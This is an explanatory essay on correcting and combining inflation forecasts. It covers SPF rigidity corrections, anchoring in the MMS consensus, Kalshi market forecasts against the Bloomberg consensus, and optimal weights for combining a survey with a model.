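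$R_q = F_q + \frac{\alpha_h}{1-\alpha_h}\left(F_q - F_{q-1}\right)$

The formula extends the latest revision in the same direction. The table shows the estimated rigidity for data from July 1990 to June 2023 and how much of the revision the formula adds.

| Quarter forecast | Rigidity | Correction, as a multiple of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Previous quarter | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Current quarter | 0.39 | 0.65 |
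| Next quarter | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| Later quarters | 0.83 | 4.7 |

These figures come from the best-fitting version of the model. The paper's summary figure for the later quarters is 0.81. If respondents have raised their forecast for the current quarter from 2.4% to 3.0%, the correction adds another 0.39 percentage points, for a total of about 3.4%. A *backcast*, a forecast for a quarter that has ended, needs almost no correction.

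Lago Alves and colleagues estimate the rigidity together with a model of inflation that has a slow trend, two temporary components and a changing seasonal pattern. They use CPI figures without seasonal adjustment because statisticians do not revise those.

### What the correction gains

The test covers 70 quarters, from the start of 2006 to mid-2023. Each January, Lago Alves and colleagues re-estimated the model on data up to the previous December. For each forecast they used only the CPI figures that respondents could have seen, plus the new survey. They repeated the exercise with a fixed 15-year window. The table shows their results for the best-fitting version, converted to root mean squared errors.

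| Quarter forecast | SPF RMSE (annualised points) | Relative RMSE, growing sample | Relative RMSE, 15-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 0.55 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Current | 1.55 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Next | 2.69 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Two quarters on | 2.84 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Three quarters on | 2.86 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Four quarters on | 2.85 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The correction clearly improves only the nowcast for the current quarter, which combines horizons of zero to two months. It reduces the nowcast's mean squared error by 42 to 47%, which the paper rounds to half. It makes almost no difference to forecasts for the next quarter and makes those for the previous quarter worse. The previous quarter's CPI is already public, so most of the remaining error probably comes from later changes to the seasonal adjustment, which forecast revisions cannot predict.

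Allowing rigidity to differ by horizon matters a lot. When Lago Alves and colleagues imposed a single value on all horizons, they estimated it at 0.22. RMSE fell by only 9% for the current quarter and rose by 41% for the previous quarter. But a version with two values, one for backcasts and one for all other horizons, did nearly as well for the current quarter as the best-fitting version.

Most of the gain comes from amplifying the latest news in the survey. Without that news, the model's forecast for the current quarter had an RMSE only 2% below the SPF's in the growing sample.

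The corrected survey's relative RMSE of 0.73 is almost the same as the ten-series Cleveland model's 0.74 against the SPF, although the samples differ. The Cleveland model needs gasoline and oil prices, while the correction uses only past inflation and the survey. Lago Alves and colleagues infer that the respondents' forecasts already contain the information in those prices, in diluted form. This fits the evidence that respondents looked at the right data but gave them too little weight. The two improvements therefore probably overlap, so anyone who already follows the Cleveland nowcast would gain less from correcting the SPF.

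The statistical evidence that the correction improves the forecasts is good but not overwhelming. The Giacomini-White test, which Lago Alves and colleagues prefer because the uncorrected survey is a special case of their model, gives a p-value of about 0.01. The Diebold-Mariano test gives about 0.05. A few dramatic quarters may also account for much of the gain. In the fourth quarter of 2008, the SPF median was about −3%, which was about six points too high. If respondents had expected 2% three months earlier, the correction would have subtracted about three more points and halved the error. By this rough calculation, that quarter accounted for about a third of the total improvement.

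### When should a correction help?

A correction that extends every revision also extends every mistake the respondents share. Lago Alves and colleagues worked out when the benefit should exceed the cost. Let $V_C$ be the error variance of the consensus, $V_I$ the typical error variance of an individual forecaster, and $V_\pi$ the variance of inflation itself. If forecasts are unbiased and respondents weigh noisy signals in the way the model assumes, the corrected forecast is more accurate when

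$\frac{2}{1/V_C + 1/V_\pi} < V_I < V_\pi$

The left-hand side is the harmonic mean of the other two variances. If $V_C$ is 2.4 and $V_\pi$ is 9, the harmonic mean is 3.8, so the individual error variance has to lie between 3.8 and 9. If it were 3, individuals would be nearly as accurate as the consensus, so their errors would be mostly shared and the correction would amplify them. If it were 10, respondents would do better to forecast average inflation every time.

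This rule is attractive because anyone can calculate the three variances from past forecasts without estimating the model. In the SPF data, it favors correcting forecasts for the current quarter, the next quarter and four quarters ahead, and it rightly favors leaving backcasts uncorrected. But the correction barely improved next-quarter forecasts, and it improved forecasts four quarters ahead only in some versions of the model. The rule can therefore help identify which horizons might benefit from correction, but it gives little indication of how much.

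The Focus survey would be well suited to testing the same idea at monthly horizons. The central bank's daily series contains the revisions, and a forecaster could estimate from past data how far to extend them.

### Do forecasts stay too close to past figures?

*Anchoring* is a psychological term for starting from a convenient number and adjusting too little. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, looked for it in the consensus collected by Money Market Services (MMS), a company that polled analysts on Fridays about the following week's American data releases. They assumed that each forecast mixes an unbiased expectation with the average of recent figures:

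$F_t = \lambda E[\pi_t] + (1-\lambda)\bar\pi_{t-1}$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, part of the error is predictable. A forecast above the recent average should have been higher still, and one below it should have been lower. This leads to a regression of the error on the gap between the forecast and the recent average:

$\pi_t - F_t = \gamma\left(F_t - \bar\pi_{t-1}\right) + u_t, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$

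For monthly headline CPI inflation from January 1993 to March 2006, Campbell and Sharpe estimated $\gamma$ at 0.26 using the average of the previous three months. That implies a weight of about 21% on the past average. If inflation has averaged 0.2% a month and current data point to 0.5%, the consensus would be about 0.44%. The gap between the consensus and the past average explained 15% of the variance of the errors, so correcting for it with hindsight would have reduced the RMSE by about 8%.

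They found nothing for core inflation. The consensus forecast was 0.2% in about two-thirds of the months, so there was hardly any variation to study.

Campbell and Sharpe were careful about what caused the bias. Forecasters may have good professional reasons to be cautious, for instance if clients read a monthly forecast as a view on the underlying trend. Bond investors also seemed to know about the bias, since yields reacted to the unpredictable part of surprises in economic data but generally not to the predictable part. The CPI results cannot confirm this, because neither part of the headline surprise moved yields much once core inflation was taken into account.

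Hess and Orbe (2011), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, objected on practical and theoretical grounds. To test whether a forecaster could have used the correction at the time, they extended the MMS data back to 1980 and forward to 2009, estimated $\gamma$ on the previous ten years, and corrected only the next forecast. The RMSE fell by 2.2% for headline CPI, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.1% for core CPI. Of the 23 economic series they examined, the correction significantly improved the forecasts of two and worsened those of two others.

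The coefficient $\gamma$ changes over time, which helps explain the disappointment. Over the full sample it was 0.15 for headline CPI, well below Campbell and Sharpe's figure. The ten-year estimates averaged 0.13, with a standard deviation almost as large.

The theoretical objection is that better-informed forecasters would produce the same pattern as anchored ones. Analysts know more than past inflation, so their forecasts differ from a time-series model's. Hess and Orbe split $\gamma$ into a part due to misuse of past inflation and a part due to analysts' additional information. For headline CPI, additional information accounted for 0.09 of the 0.15 total. They concluded that the test misclassifies this information as bias, and kept that conclusion in the journal version (Hess and Orbe, 2013).

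Their algebra does not fully support this. Let $e$ be the part of inflation that past inflation cannot predict, and let $Z$ be the adjustment that analysts make because of their additional information. If $Z$ is unrelated to past inflation, its contribution to $\gamma$ is positive only when

$\text{Cov}(e,Z) > \text{Var}(Z)$

If analysts use their information as well as possible, the two sides are equal and the contribution is zero, however much they know. A positive contribution means that they should have made larger adjustments. So extra information can produce the pattern only if analysts underuse it, which is another case of responding too little to news.

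Campbell and Sharpe's (2009) own results point the same way. When they let the forecast and the recent average have separate coefficients, the coefficient on the forecast was 0.35 and highly significant, while the one on the average was −0.15 and not significant at the usual levels. The CPI forecasts may therefore have been too cautious in general, rather than biased towards the previous three months in particular, so "anchoring", the term in the study's title, may be too specific.

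Hess and Orbe have the stronger case on the practical question, because a 2% gain on an RMSE of about 0.13 percentage points reduces the error by only about 0.003 points. Timing helps explain the contrast with the SPF. MMS respondents answered within about a week of the release, when the month was over and most of the relevant prices were known. SPF respondents answer while most of the quarter is still uncertain, and rigidity is much greater at that horizon.

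### Can a market do better on release day?

Surveys also go out of date between rounds, whereas traders in a prediction market can change their bets until the figure comes out. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) studies Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where each contract pays $1 if a stated event occurs.

The contract prices imply a probability for each possible inflation rate. Suppose the contract for annual CPI inflation above 2.8% trades at 40 cents and the one for above 2.9% at 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% probability that the published rate will be exactly 2.9%. Diercks and colleagues repeated this for every threshold and took the mean, the median and the most likely value (the mode) of the resulting distribution. They compared these release-day forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus. MAE is the mean absolute error, and all figures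 are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Headline MAE | Headline RMSE | Core MAE | Core RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.081 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| Market mean | 0.069 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Market median | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Market mode | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.100 |

For headline inflation, the market was more accurate than the consensus on every measure. Its median and mode had lower mean absolute errors, significant only at the 10% level, and its mean had a lower RMSE, significant at the 5% level. For core inflation, no difference was significant, and the market median was slightly less accurate than the consensus. The core figures also appear to be rounded to the nearest 0.01, and they differ by no more than that.

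The comparison can include at most about three years of releases, because Kalshi's contracts on annual headline inflation began in November 2022. Over 36 months, the median's lead of 0.018 points in mean absolute error adds up to 0.65 points. This is equivalent to the median being one-tenth of a point closer in six or seven more months than it was one-tenth of a point further away. Diercks and colleagues also ran 18 tests on inflation and unemployment together. Three were significant at the 10% level, while chance alone would produce about two.

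Rounding gives the market mean a small advantage over Bloomberg's consensus, which is reported in tenths of a point, while the market mean can take any value. Rounding to the nearest tenth adds about $0.1^2/12$, or 0.0008, to a mean squared error. The consensus's mean squared error is 0.0036 higher than the market mean's, so rounding may account for nearly a quarter of the difference. Rounding cannot explain why the mode also beats the consensus, because the mode is in tenths too.

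Traders also have the advantage that they can see the Bloomberg consensus before they bet. The market price is therefore closer to the forecast of a model that includes the survey than to an independent forecast.

Prices are also imperfect measures of what traders expect, because some may pay extra for a contract that protects them against high inflation. Diercks and colleagues found some sign of this, since low inflation occurred slightly more often than prices implied. The implied probabilities were otherwise fairly accurate.

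Kalshi itself claims a larger lead. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reported the company's finding that its mean absolute error was 40.1% below the consensus from February 2023 to mid-2025. In Diercks and colleagues' results, the lead is 15% for the market mean and 22% for the median and mode. The gap might come from the choice of dates, consensus or trading day, but not from a different target, because the company's report also concerns annual headline inflation, according to ChainCatcher. The outside researchers' estimate is safer because the company has a commercial interest in the larger figure.

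The company also says that its market did especially well during large shocks, which it defines as surprises above 0.2 points. Such surprises are very rare. If forecasts and outcomes are both reported in tenths of a point, the Bloomberg errors in the table are consistent with at most one such surprise in three years.

### Combining a survey with a less accurate model

The corrections above change a survey using its own past forecasts or past inflation. A forecaster can also average it with a model. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, the survey's error is $e_S$ with variance $\sigma_S^2$, and the model's is $e_M$ with variance $\sigma_M^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors. A combination that puts weight $w$ on the model has the error $we_M + (1-w)e_S$, and its mean squared error is

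$\text{MSE}(w) = w^2\sigma_M^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_S^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_S\sigma_M$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$w^* = \frac{\sigma_S^2 - \rho\sigma_S\sigma_M}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_M^2 - 2\rho\sigma_S\sigma_M}$

The numerator is positive whenever $\rho$ is below $\sigma_S/\sigma_M$. A model that is less accurate than the survey should therefore still get some weight, as long as its errors are not too strongly correlated with the survey's.

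For example, a survey might have an RMSE of 0.10 percentage points and a model 0.12, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. The numerator is then 0.0100 − 0.0072 = 0.0028 and the denominator is 0.0100 + 0.0144 − 0.0144 = 0.0100, so the best weight on the model is 0.28. If the survey forecasts 0.30% and the model 0.40%, the combined forecast is about 0.33%. Its RMSE is 0.096, 4% lower than the survey's, even though the model's RMSE is 20% higher than the survey's.

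The benefit depends heavily on the correlation, as the next table shows for the same two forecasts.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | RMSE with the best weight | RMSE with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 0.90 | −0.29 | 0.099 | 0.107 |

A simple average of survey and model forecasts is nearly as accurate as the best weighted average when their errors are fairly independent, but less accurate than the survey alone when they are not. Brazilian nowcasts that averaged the survey with many poor models had this problem.

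The negative weight in the last row is part of how the SPF correction works. With a rigidity of 0.39, the corrected forecast puts a weight of 1.65 on the latest consensus and −0.65 on the one from three months earlier. Lago Alves and colleagues' results imply that the errors of those two forecasts have a correlation of roughly 0.93. This is higher than the ratio of their RMSEs, 0.58, so the best weight on the older forecast is negative. The anchoring correction has the same form, with weights of 1.26 on the survey and −0.26 on recent inflation.

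A forecaster doesn't know the best weight in advance but can estimate it by regressing the survey's past errors on the past differences between the model and the survey. With 48 months of independent data like those in the example, the 95% interval for the weight runs from about 0.01 to 0.55. Error in the estimated weight reduces the expected gain from 4% to about 3%. With 12 months of data, almost none of the gain remains.

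Real forecasts' errors may also be more correlated than the example assumes. The year-ahead results for the Federal Reserve staff, Blue Chip and their average imply a correlation of about 0.92 between the two forecasters' errors, which is why averaging their forecasts cut mean squared error by less than 3% from Blue Chip's.
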